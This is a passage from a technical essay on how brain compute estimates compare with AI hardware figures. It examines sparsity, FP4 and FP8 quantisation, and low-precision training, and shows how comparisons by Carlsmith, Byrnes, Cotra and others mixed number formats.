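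Because the estimate starts from actual synapses, it also leaves out connections that don't exist, which would account for practically all the zero weights. In principle, 10^11 neurons could form 10^22 connections, but the brain has at most about 10^15 synapses, or one for every ten million possible connections.

Defenders of the sparse figure can reply that a brain estimate describes enough compute to perform tasks. If a pruned network performs a task as well as the original, the removed multiplications were unnecessary, and a chip that skips them finishes the task in half the time. This argument is good when someone has pruned and tested the network. Applied to the brain estimate, it implies that half the spikes through synapses are also unnecessary. They may be, since the estimate was never meant as a minimum.

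Anyone who believes that a brain model would still work after pruning to the 2:4 pattern can halve the brain estimate and keep the dense peak. This gives the same ratio as using the full estimate with the sparse peak, and it lets readers see the assumption. There is little evidence for that assumption. Language models pruned to the 2:4 pattern often lose much of their accuracy unless they are retrained at length, and there is no working brain model to test. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, researchers had not managed to simulate even a worm with 302 neurons well enough to match its behaviour across a wide range of situations.

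The reply is stronger when the brain estimate comes from an artificial network. Carlsmith also made estimates by scaling up the compute used by networks that imitate one part of the nervous system. One of these networks, which Batty and colleagues built in 2017, predicts the spikes of retinal cells. It uses about 53,000 multiply-accumulates per 0.83-millisecond step. Carlsmith counts each as two operations, which gives roughly 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

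That count includes every multiplication, including those by zero, and uses a fixed time step. A sparse peak also counts multiplications by zero, so the comparison treats zeros the same way on both sides. However, the sparse peak would apply only if someone could prune the retina network to the 2:4 pattern without making its predictions worse.

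## How few bits artificial neural networks need

The precision of real synapses matters most for simulating them. If the goal is only for a computer to do what humans do, such as solve a maths problem or write a program, the number of bits an artificial network needs for that task matters more. If the network does as well in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic as at higher precision, a chip's 8-bit or 4-bit peak is evidence about the hardware the task needs, whatever the brain's precision.

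Eight bits are enough to train and run large language models. Four bits are nearly enough, but researchers disagree about how much quality the models lose, and many "4-bit" models do much of their arithmetic in longer formats.

### Fitting numbers into FP4

Quantisation means converting a network's numbers to a shorter format. In FP4 that means rounding to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, after a shared scale has brought each block of numbers into that range. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) sets out NVIDIA's procedure. Leaving aside a second scale for the whole matrix, it works like this:

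1. Take the largest number in a block of 16, ignoring signs, and divide it by 6, the largest FP4 value. The result is the block's scale.
2. Divide every number in the block by the scale.
3. Round each result to the nearest FP4 value and store it.
4. Multiply the stored value by the scale to get back an approximation of the original.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 2.25. The scale is then 2.25 ÷ 6 = 0.375, and four of the block's sixteen numbers might change as follows:

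| Original | Divided by 0.375 | Nearest FP4 value | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 6 | 6 | 2.25 |
| −0.8 | −2.13 | −2 | −0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

The largest number comes back exactly, 0.3 comes back 25% too large, and 0.08 becomes zero. The matrix unit multiplies the FP4 values, adds up the products for a block and then applies the scales to that partial sum. Because it doesn't rescale each number before multiplying, the multiplications are 4-bit.

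Outliers cause most of the error. If one number in the block were 22.5, the scale would rise to 3.75, and every number smaller than about 0.94 would become zero. Small blocks limit this loss to a few numbers. MXFP4, an industry-standard alternative to NVFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. In the example, it would need a scale of 0.5, and 2.25 would become 2, but it takes only 4.25 bits per number, slightly less than NVFP4's 4.5.

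### What stays in longer formats

Adding with few bits is riskier than multiplying with few bits. When DeepSeek trained V3 in FP8, the H800's matrix units kept only about 14 bits of each running sum, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. To avoid this, DeepSeek's engineers moved the partial sum to the vector units after every 128 products and added it to a total kept in FP32.

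*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar problem with an NVIDIA model of 550 billion weights. About 8 trillion tokens into training, the model's predictions suddenly started getting worse. To save communication time, the engineers had shortened one layer's gradient sums from FP32 to BF16. Gradients determine how far each weight moves in a training step, and the shorter format lost some small contributions to the sums. The engineers fixed the problem by going back to FP32.

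Training also needs a higher-precision copy of the weights. A single step changes a weight very slightly, but the FP4 values nearest to 1 are 0.5 and 1.5, so rounding would erase nearly every change. The training program therefore keeps a master copy in FP32, where small changes can accumulate, and makes a new 4-bit copy for the multiplications. NVIDIA randomly rounds gradients up or down to avoid a consistent bias. A gradient of 0.1 becomes 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1.

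Some layers don't tolerate FP4. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 experiments, training broke down when every linear layer (a layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights) used the format. NVIDIA kept 16% of the linear layers in its main test model in BF16, along with attention and several smaller parts. If those layers did 16% of the multiplications, a B200 would finish the linear layers at most 2.7 times as fast as in BF16, although its dense FP4 peak is four times its dense BF16 peak.

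Real gains are smaller still. NVIDIA trained Llama 3 8B on GB200s, which pair Blackwell chips with its Grace processor. Each Blackwell chip reached 1,165 TFLOPS in BF16, 1,547 in FP8 and 1,850 in NVFP4, so the NVFP4 run was 1.59 times as fast as the BF16 run. The NVFP4 run reached less than a fifth of Blackwell's dense FP4 peak of 10 PFLOPS, whereas the BF16 run reached nearly half of the dense BF16 peak. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 sped up the whole training process of a 4-billion-weight model by only about 20%.

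### Running a model in 8 or 4 bits

A "4-bit model" usually has 4-bit weights, but its activations may use more bits. Linear layers multiply weights by activations, and a chip reaches its FP4 peak only if both are 4-bit. NVIDIA released a 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra that runs with 4-bit activations on Blackwell but 16-bit activations on Hopper, which has no FP4 circuits. On Hopper, the 4-bit weights save memory, but the relevant peak is still the 16-bit one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit activations, so *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) had to shorten the activations before those layers could use Rubin's faster FP4 circuits.

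Developers also choose which weights to shorten. Many large models consist mainly of "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process any given token. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit release all use 4-bit weights mostly in the experts. Experts take up most of the memory and contain few outliers. DeepSeek also trained its model to cope with the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the expert weights were rounded to FP4 during that training, then converted back to FP8 for the computation.

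With these precautions, 8-bit formats reduce accuracy very little. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that converting the experts of its 375-billion-weight model to FP8 raised the average score on three tests by 0.05 points. Converting nearly the whole model to FP8 lowered it by 0.88 points.

FP4 lowers accuracy slightly but measurably. Over seven tests, NVFP4 lowered the average score of the same 375-billion-weight model by 0.6 points, and that of a 32-billion-weight model by 1.1. Some individual scores changed more, in both directions. Compared with FP8, the smaller model's score fell from 89.1 to 85.4 on following instructions and from 93.9 to 91.1 on competition maths, but rose from 94.8 to 96.6 on GSM8K. All these tests use short texts, so they may miss errors that appear in longer ones.

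*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a bigger loss with NVFP4 in Llama 3.1 8B, whose GSM8K score fell from 85.8% to 82.0%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.3 points, which is within the noise, so testing on MMLU alone would have made FP4 look harmless. Long chains of reasoning are a particular worry because each step builds on earlier ones and rounding errors can accumulate (*ReSET*, 2026).

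NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a more positive result. The NVFP4 version of Super, a 120-billion-weight model, kept a median of 99.62% of BF16 accuracy over 36 benchmarks, with 2.43 times the BF16 throughput. However, this version had extra training to recover accuracy lost to rounding. The median also doesn't show how much accuracy fell in the worst cases, and about half of the benchmarks must have kept less than 99.62%.

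In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) write that serving models in FP4 on NVIDIA's chips loses quality compared with FP8, but they don't say how much. They therefore compared Google's Ironwood with the B200 and B300 in FP8, and found that Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar. NVIDIA's chips still lead in FP4, which Ironwood lacks, but Ibarra and colleagues expect that to change with Google's TPU 8i, which they say has native FP4. For now, the choice between Ironwood and NVIDIA's chips depends partly on whether the buyer considers FP4 good enough.

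Some of the disagreement comes from the method of rounding. Egiazarian and Panferov (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, found that existing methods worked poorly with both FP4 formats, and that FP4 did not automatically improve on 4-bit integers. Techniques for handling outliers did little for NVFP4, whose small blocks already limit their effect, while MXFP4 lost accuracy because of its coarse scales. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) has since used better scaling to reduce the average accuracy gap between the two formats from 10% to under 1%. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026), MXFP4 gave the best result on two Qwen models, while NVFP4 did best on a third and on the Llama models. The choice of method mattered as much as the choice of format. A poor score in FP4 may therefore reflect a poor conversion,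 and it is too early to treat any single figure as the loss of accuracy from 4-bit arithmetic.

### Training in 8 or 4 bits

Researchers usually judge low-precision training by the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They train two otherwise identical models, one in the low-precision format and one in a higher-precision format, and report the difference in loss as a percentage.

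| Training test | Format | Weights | Tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's two test models | FP8 | 16 and 230 billion | about 1 trillion | under 0.25% (vs BF16) |
| NVIDIA's main test, 2025 | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% at the end (vs FP8) |
| NVIDIA's comparison of formats | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 1.5% (vs BF16) |
| NVIDIA's comparison of formats | MXFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 2.5% (vs BF16) |
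| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVFP4 | 550 billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% (vs BF16 branches) |

DeepSeek then trained V3, which has 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens in FP8. Nobody trained a BF16 version of V3 to compare it with, so the evidence comes from the two smaller models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives their sizes. DeepSeek considers a 0.25% gap within the normal randomness of training.

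NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model in 4 bits, and its loss stayed within 1% of its FP8 counterpart's for most of the run, though the gap widened at the end. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model. On coding it scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a difference NVIDIA suspects is noise. Both models ran these tests in BF16, so the scores reflect the effect of training in 4 bits but not of running in 4 bits.

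In 2026, NVIDIA trained a larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, in NVFP4 from start to finish. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching a copy to an 8-bit format late in training improved the loss but not the test scores. As far as NVIDIA knew in June, Nemotron 3 Ultra was the largest stable and accurate NVFP4 training run.

The figure for Ultra is less reliable than the others. A full BF16 run would have been too expensive, so NVIDIA copied the partly trained model at three points, continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared its loss with that of the FP4 run. A model trained in BF16 from the start might have shown a larger advantage. At the last of the three points the gap shrank to 0.03%, but by then training had become unstable and both versions were getting worse, so the smaller gap is weak evidence about FP4. Switching to BF16 didn't stop the instability, which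 suggests that the 4-bit format wasn't the cause. NVIDIA never found the cause and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

NVIDIA sells the chips that benefit from FP4, so results from other groups are important evidence. Anand and Su (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, found recurring instabilities in formats with block scales and ways to reduce them. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced the loss gap of NVIDIA's method from 0.94% to 0.59%. *Dory1.0-4B* used NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and BF16 for the rest of a planned 6 trillion. It is unknown whether the strongest closed models are trained in FP4, because their developers publish little about training.

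### What a 4-bit operation is worth

A 1.5% gap in loss can represent a lot of computing. In NVIDIA's comparison, MXFP4 was about one percentage point behind NVFP4 and needed 36% more tokens to catch up. If closing each point took the same proportional increase in tokens, closing NVFP4's own 1.5% gap to BF16 would take nearly 60% more. That would cancel out the 1.59-fold speedup that NVIDIA measured on a different model of about the same size. This is a rough extrapolation, and 4-bit training may be more worthwhile in larger models, where the gaps have been smaller.

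Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to measure this exchange rate systematically. They trained 465 small language models in formats of 3 to 16 bits, and found that using fewer bits had much the same effect as having fewer weights. If a model has N weights and uses P bits, it predicts text about as well as a high-precision model with N_eff weights. With their fitted constants, the formula is:

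N_eff = N × (1 − e^(0.30 − P/2.67)) × (1 − e^(1.41 − P/2.21)) × (1 − e^(2.42 − P/0.96))

The three brackets stand for the weights, the activations, and the stored values that attention looks up for earlier tokens. Their product is 0.93 × 0.89 × 1.00 = 0.83 at 8 bits and 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.19 at 4 bits. A 4-bit model with 10 billion weights would therefore do about as well as a 16-bit model with 1.9 billion.

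The number of operations in training is proportional to the number of weights, so by this formula a 4-bit operation is worth about a fifth of a 16-bit one. A B200's dense FP4 peak of 9,000 TFLOPS would be worth about 1,700 TFLOPS in 16-bit terms, less than its dense BF16 peak of 2,250. Its dense FP8 peak of 4,500 would be worth about 3,700. Kumar and colleagues accordingly put the best training precision at 7 to 8 bits, assuming that the compute an operation takes is proportional to its bits.

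The general idea has held up better than the constants. Kumar and colleagues fitted the constants to models with at most 220 million weights, using integer formats, and tested the predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion. They warned that the values would change with the network and the data. They also gave each whole matrix of activations a single scale, so one outlier could reduce the precision of all the other values. That probably explains much of the low 0.33 for activations, and block scales address this problem.

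*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fitted short floating-point formats poorly. *QuEST* (2025) kept the idea of an effective number of weights but used a better training method, which lowered the best precision to around 4 bits. *Quartet* (2025) modelled the effects of low precision separately for the two passes of training. Short formats act like a loss of weights in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, and like a loss of training data in the backward pass, when the program calculates the gradients. *Quartet* concluded that, with its own method, FP4 might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Researchers still use the formula's basic form, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) applies a version of it to models with very short weights.

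A 4-bit operation is therefore worth less than a 16-bit one, and how much less depends on the training method. An estimate of one-fifth the value now looks too low. The token comparison above suggests nearer three-fifths for a small model that keeps its sensitive layers in BF16.

Kumar and colleagues also studied models that train in 16 bits and switch to a shorter format afterwards. The damage from switching grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, so ten times as much data caused about three times as much damage. For the same data, larger models suffered less, which fits the smaller loss in the larger *K2-Horizon* model. Modern small models train on far more data per weight than older ones did, so early tests may make 4-bit rounding look safer than it is for modern small models.

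### How long adoption takes

A chip can have a fast format for years before most developers train with it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) reports that FP16 and BF16 were each used to train half of new notable models after about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it will become the standard around 2028, and 4-bit training may come later.

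These dates are approximate. Epoch AI used a language model to read papers and code, and could identify the training format of only 272 of 837 models. A manual check of 194 cases found eight errors. Many of the missing models are recent and well known. Models that adopted a format early also tended to be among those with the most training compute, so the leading developers may switch sooner than the overall figures suggest.

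NVIDIA introduced the H100 in 2022 with support for FP8, the format that gives the chip its highest dense peak. Meta still used BF16 when it trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on H100s in 2024. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* states that no large open-source model had been trained in FP8 before V3, which came out in December 2024, more than two years after the H100 was introduced.

Developers have adopted number formats with fewer bits faster for running models than for training them, because they can convert a finished model without repeating its training. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with 4-bit expert weights in 2025, when most developers were still training in 16 bits.

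## Which hardware figures published brain comparisons used

People who compare a computer with the brain usually give one speed for the computer and no number format. Readers can often work out the format, because the speed matches only one of the maker's published figures. The comparisons in this section use 16-bit peaks, 64-bit measurements and sparse peaks, sometimes side by side.

### Carlsmith's chart

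Carlsmith plots his brain estimates next to NVIDIA's V100, at about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He doesn't give the number format for either figure.

The V100 figure matches the chip's dense 16-bit peak on matrix units, 125 TFLOPS. Epoch AI lists the chip's FP32 peak as 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s (16 TFLOPS), about an eighth of that. Matching a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s takes eight V100s at the 16-bit peak and about 63 at the FP32 peak.

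The Fugaku figure is a measured speed in FP64. Fujitsu (2020), the machine's co-developer, reported 415.53 PFLOPS on the HPL benchmark in June 2020, or 81% of the peak of the part of the machine it tested. A note in the Open Philanthropy edition of Carlsmith's report gives a range of 4 to 5 × 10^17 FLOPS, which probably runs from the measured speed to the FP64 peak.

Fugaku has many other figures. The peaks below come from AnandTech's *New #1 Supercomputer*, and the November results come from insideHPC's *At SC20* (2020). HPL-AI is the earlier name of the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP.

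| Fugaku in 2020 | Kind of figure | PFLOPS (POPS for INT8) | Brains at 10^15 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG, June | measured, FP64 | 13.4 | 13 |
| HPL, June | measured, FP64 | 416 | 416 |
| HPL, November | measured, FP64 | 442 | 442 |
| FP64 | peak | 537 | 537 |
| HPL-AI, June | measured, mixed precision | 1,421 | 1,421 |
| HPL-AI, November | measured, mixed precision | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| FP16 | peak | 2,150 | 2,150 |
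| INT8 | peak | 4,300 | 4,300 |

The lowest figure comes from HPCG, a benchmark that solves equations whose matrix is mostly zeros. Such problems need a lot of memory traffic per operation, and Fugaku ran HPCG at about a thirtieth of its HPL speed, both in FP64. The choice of program matters more than the choice of format for this machine, since changing from FP64 to INT8 multiplies the peak by only eight. A brain simulation that fetches each synapse's weight when a spike arrives would probably behave more like HPCG than HPL.

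Carlsmith's chart implies that Fugaku is about 4,000 times as fast as a V100. The ratio is much larger if we use the same measure for both, at about 17,000 in 16-bit peak and about 77,000 in measured FP64. We can estimate the FP64 ratio from the supercomputer Summit, which got nearly all its speed from 27,648 V100s. TOP500 (2020) lists Summit's HPL result as 148.6 PFLOPS, or about 5.4 TFLOPS per V100.

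Price comparisons are misleading in the same way. Carlsmith gives about $10,000 for a V100 and $1 billion for Fugaku, so the V100 seems to offer 25 times as much speed per dollar. That advantage falls to nearly sixfold if both figures are 16-bit peaks, and nearly disappears if both are measured FP64 speeds. Even these ratios overstate the V100's advantage, because its price leaves out the rest of the computer, while Fugaku's $1 billion was a six-year budget that included developing the technology.

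None of this changes Carlsmith's main conclusion that the computers of 2020 covered the brain estimates he found most plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A factor of eight matters little in a range that spans four orders of magnitude. The V100's throughput is within that range in both FP16 and FP32, and Fugaku's is above it in every row of the table except HPCG.

The V100's format matters more for one of Carlsmith's minor estimates, which uses the chip's peak throughput to estimate the brain's. He finds that the brain's capacity for moving information is similar to the V100's or lower, and suggests that its computing capacity may be too, at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. With the V100's FP32 figure, the same argument would give 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not vetted this estimate much and gave it little weight.

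### Three more machines in a footnote

The same note lists "the A100" at 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for about $200,000, which would make one chip equal to five brains at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Both numbers describe the DGX A100, a system with eight A100s. Eight chips at the sparse FP16 peak of 624 TFLOPS come to 4.99 PFLOPS. A single A100 peaks at 0.31 PFLOPS in dense FP16, or about a third of a brain. Reading the listed figure as one chip's dense FP16 peak therefore overstates it sixteenfold, with a factor of eight from the number of chips and a factor of two from sparsity.

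The note also lists NVIDIA's SuperPOD, a cluster of DGX A100s, at about 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s of "AI performance", which equals the total for 140 DGX A100s at the same sparse rate. The last machine is a Google supercomputer with a peak of 430 PFLOPS. That figure is almost certainly for BF16, because the TPUs of that period did their matrix arithmetic in BF16.

In the printed figures, Google's machine and Fugaku are about equally fast, and the SuperPOD is faster than both. Measured by dense 16-bit peaks, Fugaku is about five times as fast as Google's machine and six times as fast as the SuperPOD. Carlsmith used these numbers only as rough landmarks, so the mistake didn't harm his argument, but anyone who reuses them to rank the computers will get the order wrong.

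### The 200-kilowatt brain

A mismatch of about a thousandfold appears in Steven Byrnes's discussion of energy use in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021). Byrnes was disputing a forecast that assumed computers would be much less efficient than brains. Byrnes took 10^15 FLOP/s as the median estimate for simulating a brain and guessed that existing hardware did 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the simulation would draw 200 kilowatts, or about $20 of electricity per hour. The brain uses about 20 watts, so the simulation would need 10,000 times as much power.

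A commenter, apparently Jacob Cannell, replied that this was too high by a factor of 1,000. The commenter said an A100 provides over 10^15 peak operations per second, and about half as many FLOP/s, for only 250 watts. The commenter also preferred a lower brain estimate of 10^14 operations per second, based on 10^14 synapses each receiving about one spike per second, and thought floating-point arithmetic was unnecessary.

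Byrnes traced the 5 × 10^9 figure to a list of supercomputers. The A100 figure is equivalent to 5 × 10^12 operations per joule. Byrnes guessed that a little of the gap came from counting integer operations instead of FLOPs, and most of it from counting matrix operations instead of operations on arbitrary numbers fetched from memory. The commenter replied that GPUs, such as the A100, beat ordinary processors at nearly everything, and that supercomputers built from ordinary processors are irrelevant to human-level AI. Byrnes then added a note to the post pointing to the comment.

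Fugaku allows a more exact breakdown because it has no GPUs and TOP500 lists its power use during the HPL run, 28.3 megawatts.

| Hardware figure | Operations per joule | Gain over previous row | Power for 10^15 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's figure | 5 × 10^9 | – | 200 kW |
| Fugaku, FP64, measured | 1.5 × 10^10 | 2.9× | 68 kW |
| Fugaku, FP64, peak | 1.8 × 10^10 | 1.2× | 55 kW |
| Fugaku, INT8, peak | 1.5 × 10^11 | 8× | 6.9 kW |
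| A100, INT8, dense peak | 2.5 × 10^12 | 17× | 400 W |
| A100, INT8, sparse peak | 5.0 × 10^12 | 2× | 200 W |

The gains multiply to about 1,000. The first gain arises because Byrnes's figure was low even for supercomputers of the time. The eightfold gain comes from using 8-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones, and the factor of 17 comes from replacing a machine full of ordinary processors with a chip that has matrix units. Part of that factor of 17 is an accounting difference, since Fugaku's power figure covers a whole supercomputer and the A100's 250 watts covers one card. The Fugaku rows also assume that the machine would draw the same power in INT8 as in FP64.

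The last factor of two comes from sparsity. The A100's INT8 peak is 624 TOPS dense and 1,248 TOPS sparse, so only the sparse figure exceeds 10^15 operations per second. The "half as many" FLOP/s in the comment is the sparse FP16 peak. Without sparsity, reaching 10^15 INT8 operations per second takes 1.6 A100s and 400 watts.

Summit is evidence that ordinary processors alone don't explain the gap. It ran on V100s, yet it did 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP per joule on HPL, the same as Fugaku, which used ordinary processors. GPUs had no clear advantage over the best ordinary processors in measured FP64. Their advantage is much larger in short formats on matrix units, which HPL does not allow. The roboticist Hans Moravec warned about this kind of comparison in 1988, in a passage quoted in Carlsmith's notes. He wrote that if additions per second were the only measure of a computer, a few hundred dollars' worth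 of fast adders could beat a $10 million supercomputer while being useless for anything else.

A matrix unit is quite useful, but Byrnes's objection about fetching numbers from memory was a good one. On the commenter's own estimate, 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second. If the chip must fetch a one-byte weight for each spike, an A100 with 1,555 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth can handle 1.6 × 10^12 spikes per second. Matching the brain would take 64 A100s drawing 16 kilowatts, whereas a calculation from the INT8 peak gives 40 watts using the dense figure or 20 using the sparse one. There is good reason to distrust the sparse figure, since it would make the A100 exactly as efficient as a brain.

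This calculation assumes that the program has to imitate every synapse. Byrnes did not accept that assumption and, when pressed, guessed that a well-adapted program would need less than one operation per spike through a synapse. Byrnes and the commenter also disagreed about Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse. The commenter thought the upper end relied on one outlying expert plus padding, while Byrnes was content to defer to the middle of the range.

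### Seventeen cards

A commenter who works on AI accelerators made a different estimate under a later post by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The estimate assumes 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and one multiply-accumulate per connection every millisecond. The total is 6.8 × 10^16 multiply-accumulates per second, which the commenter equated with 68,000 TOPS and 17 accelerator cards.

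Dividing 68,000 TOPS by 17 cards gives 4,000 TOPS per card, which matches the H100's sparse 8-bit peak of 3,958. Using the dense peak would double the number of cards to 34. The commenter also counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation, while NVIDIA counts it as two, and correcting for this raises the number to 69. The original answer was too low by a factor of four, and the commenter did not state the number format or the use of sparsity in the calculation.

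The commenter knew that peak throughput was optimistic and allowed up to 48 cards, but memory required more. At one byte per connection, the weights fill 68 terabytes, and 48 cards hold about 3.8 terabytes, so the final estimate was 960 cards. That estimate doesn't depend on the FLOP/s figure. Byrnes objected to the brain side of the calculation, suggesting that a count of synapses overstates the brain's storage capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because groups of synapses or whole columns of neurons may work as single units.

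### Drexler's petaflop machine

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a machine with 1 PFLOP/s probably has more computing capacity than a human brain, perhaps ten times as much or more. Drexler compared the computing that AI systems needed for particular tasks with the share of the brain that might do the same work. Carlsmith lists two of these comparisons:

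- Baidu's speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, needs about 10^9 FLOP/s. If the task occupies 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10^12.
- Google's translation system needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate a sentence per second. At 1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10^13.

A petaflop machine would then have between 100 and 1,000 times the brain's capacity. But "1 PFLOP/s" does not specify a number format, and the hardware needed to reach it depends on the format. It takes 8 V100s at their dense FP16 peak, about 63 at their FP32 peak, or about 186 at the FP64 speed they reached in Summit.

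Drexler's conclusion holds under any of these readings. Eight V100s supply 0.13 PFLOP/s at their FP32 peak, which is 13 times the larger estimate. At Summit's measured FP64 speed they supply 0.04 PFLOP/s, about four times that estimate. The 16-bit peak is also a reasonable choice, because the estimates start from neural networks, which can usually run in 16 bits.

The estimate's weak point is the share of the brain it assigns to translation. If that share is 0.01% instead of 1%, the estimate rises to 10^15 FLOP/s and the petaflop machine only just matches the brain, even with the most favourable format. Carlsmith had not vetted Drexler's numbers. He doubted that such shares have clear values, and compared a similar estimate for vision to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

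### Cotra's price for a lifetime of computing

Byrnes's 2021 post responded to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy whose 2020 draft report used several "biological anchors" to forecast when AI would transform the world. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) to get 10^24 FLOP for a brain's experience from birth to adulthood. According to Byrnes, Cotra put the cost of that much computing at about $10 million in 2019, which implies a hardware figure of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

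Cotra's price is consistent with more than one number format. A V100 cost $8,799 in 2020, according to Carlsmith's notes. Counting only the chip's price, a V100 running for three years would deliver 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at its dense FP16 peak and 1.7 × 10^17 at its FP32 peak. Cotra's price fits an FP32 chip at 58% utilisation or an FP16 chip at 7%. It also fits FP16 at a more typical utilisation if it includes electricity, the rest of the machine and a cloud provider's profit.

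| Basis for 10^24 FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cotra's figure, as Byrnes reports it | $10 million |
| V100 hardware only, FP32 peak | $5.8 million |
| V100 hardware only, FP16 dense peak | $0.75 million |

The price someone paid for computing is in some ways a better basis for comparison than a peak-throughput figure, because it can reflect utilisation and overheads. It still has to be for the number format the work needs, since a price for 16-bit training would overstate the cost of a brain model that could run in 8 bits.

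An inefficiency factor centred on 1,000 mattered at least as much to Cotra's forecast. Cotra multiplied the 10^24 by this factor because human-made devices often use far more energy than their biological counterparts, but gave the lifetime anchor only 5% weight. Byrnes objected that the FLOP estimate already included the inefficiency of computers, and used the 200 kilowatts to illustrate this, since multiplying by another 1,000 would give 200 megawatts for a job the brain does with 20 watts.

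With the A100's dense INT8 peak, the same multiplication gives 400 kilowatts, which sounds much less absurd. Byrnes's objection doesn't depend on the energy figure, though. If 10^15 FLOP/s is already what a computer needs to do the brain's work, multiplying it by a penalty for using a computer counts the penalty twice. Cotra's other reasons for the factor, including the large amounts of data that neural networks need, don't depend on energy either.

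### Kurzweil's computations per dollar

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long plotted how much computing a dollar buys. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 trillion connections each performing 200 calculations per second. He didn't say how many bits a calculation involves. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil put Google's TPU v5e at about 130 billion computations per second per dollar, which works out to about $7,700 for 10^15 computations per second.

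"Computations per second" could refer to any number format. Epoch AI lists the TPU v5e's BF16 peak as 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the chip's INT8 peak is about twice that. At 130 billion computations per second per dollar, the chip would cost about $1,500 if the figure is for BF16, or $3,000 if it is for INT8. In the INT8 case, a buyer who needs BF16 would pay about $15,400 for 10^15 operations per second.

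The series as a whole has a larger inconsistency. Its earlier entries include Pentium processors, which had no matrix units and did floating-point arithmetic in 32 bits or more, while its latest entry is a chip built around matrix units for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Part of the improvement per dollar between them therefore comes from a change in what counts as a computation. This is real progress for neural networks, but programs that need FP64 have gained much less.

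### Pricing a human on recent chips

Informal comparisons now use newer chips but are no more precise. In an undated forum comment, joshjob42 estimated that a very large model could do the work of one human for about $2 to $4 per hour at B200 prices. The estimate seems to be based on how fast a model produces text, and the comment doesn't specify a number format for the hardware.

If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the peak throughput of a B200 equals that of 2.25 brains in dense BF16, 4.5 in dense FP8, 9 in dense FP4 and 18 in sparse FP4. At the same hourly price for the chip, the price per brain is therefore eight times as high in dense BF16 as in sparse FP4.

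For a whole rack, the range is wide enough to support almost any headline. At the same brain estimate, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, with its 72 packages, is worth:

| Peak for the rack | PFLOPS | Brains at 10^15 per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, native, dense | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| BF16, dense | 288 | 288 |
| FP8, dense | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| FP4, dense | 2,520 | 2,520 |
| FP4, sparse | 3,600 | 3,600 |

The highest brain count for the rack is 1,500 times the lowest. Carlsmith's Fugaku figure is measured FP64 throughput, and by that convention the rack would probably count as about two brains. It would count as thousands by the convention behind the A100 figure in his notes, which is a sparse peak in a short format.

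## How the choice of figure moves the date of brain-equivalent hardware

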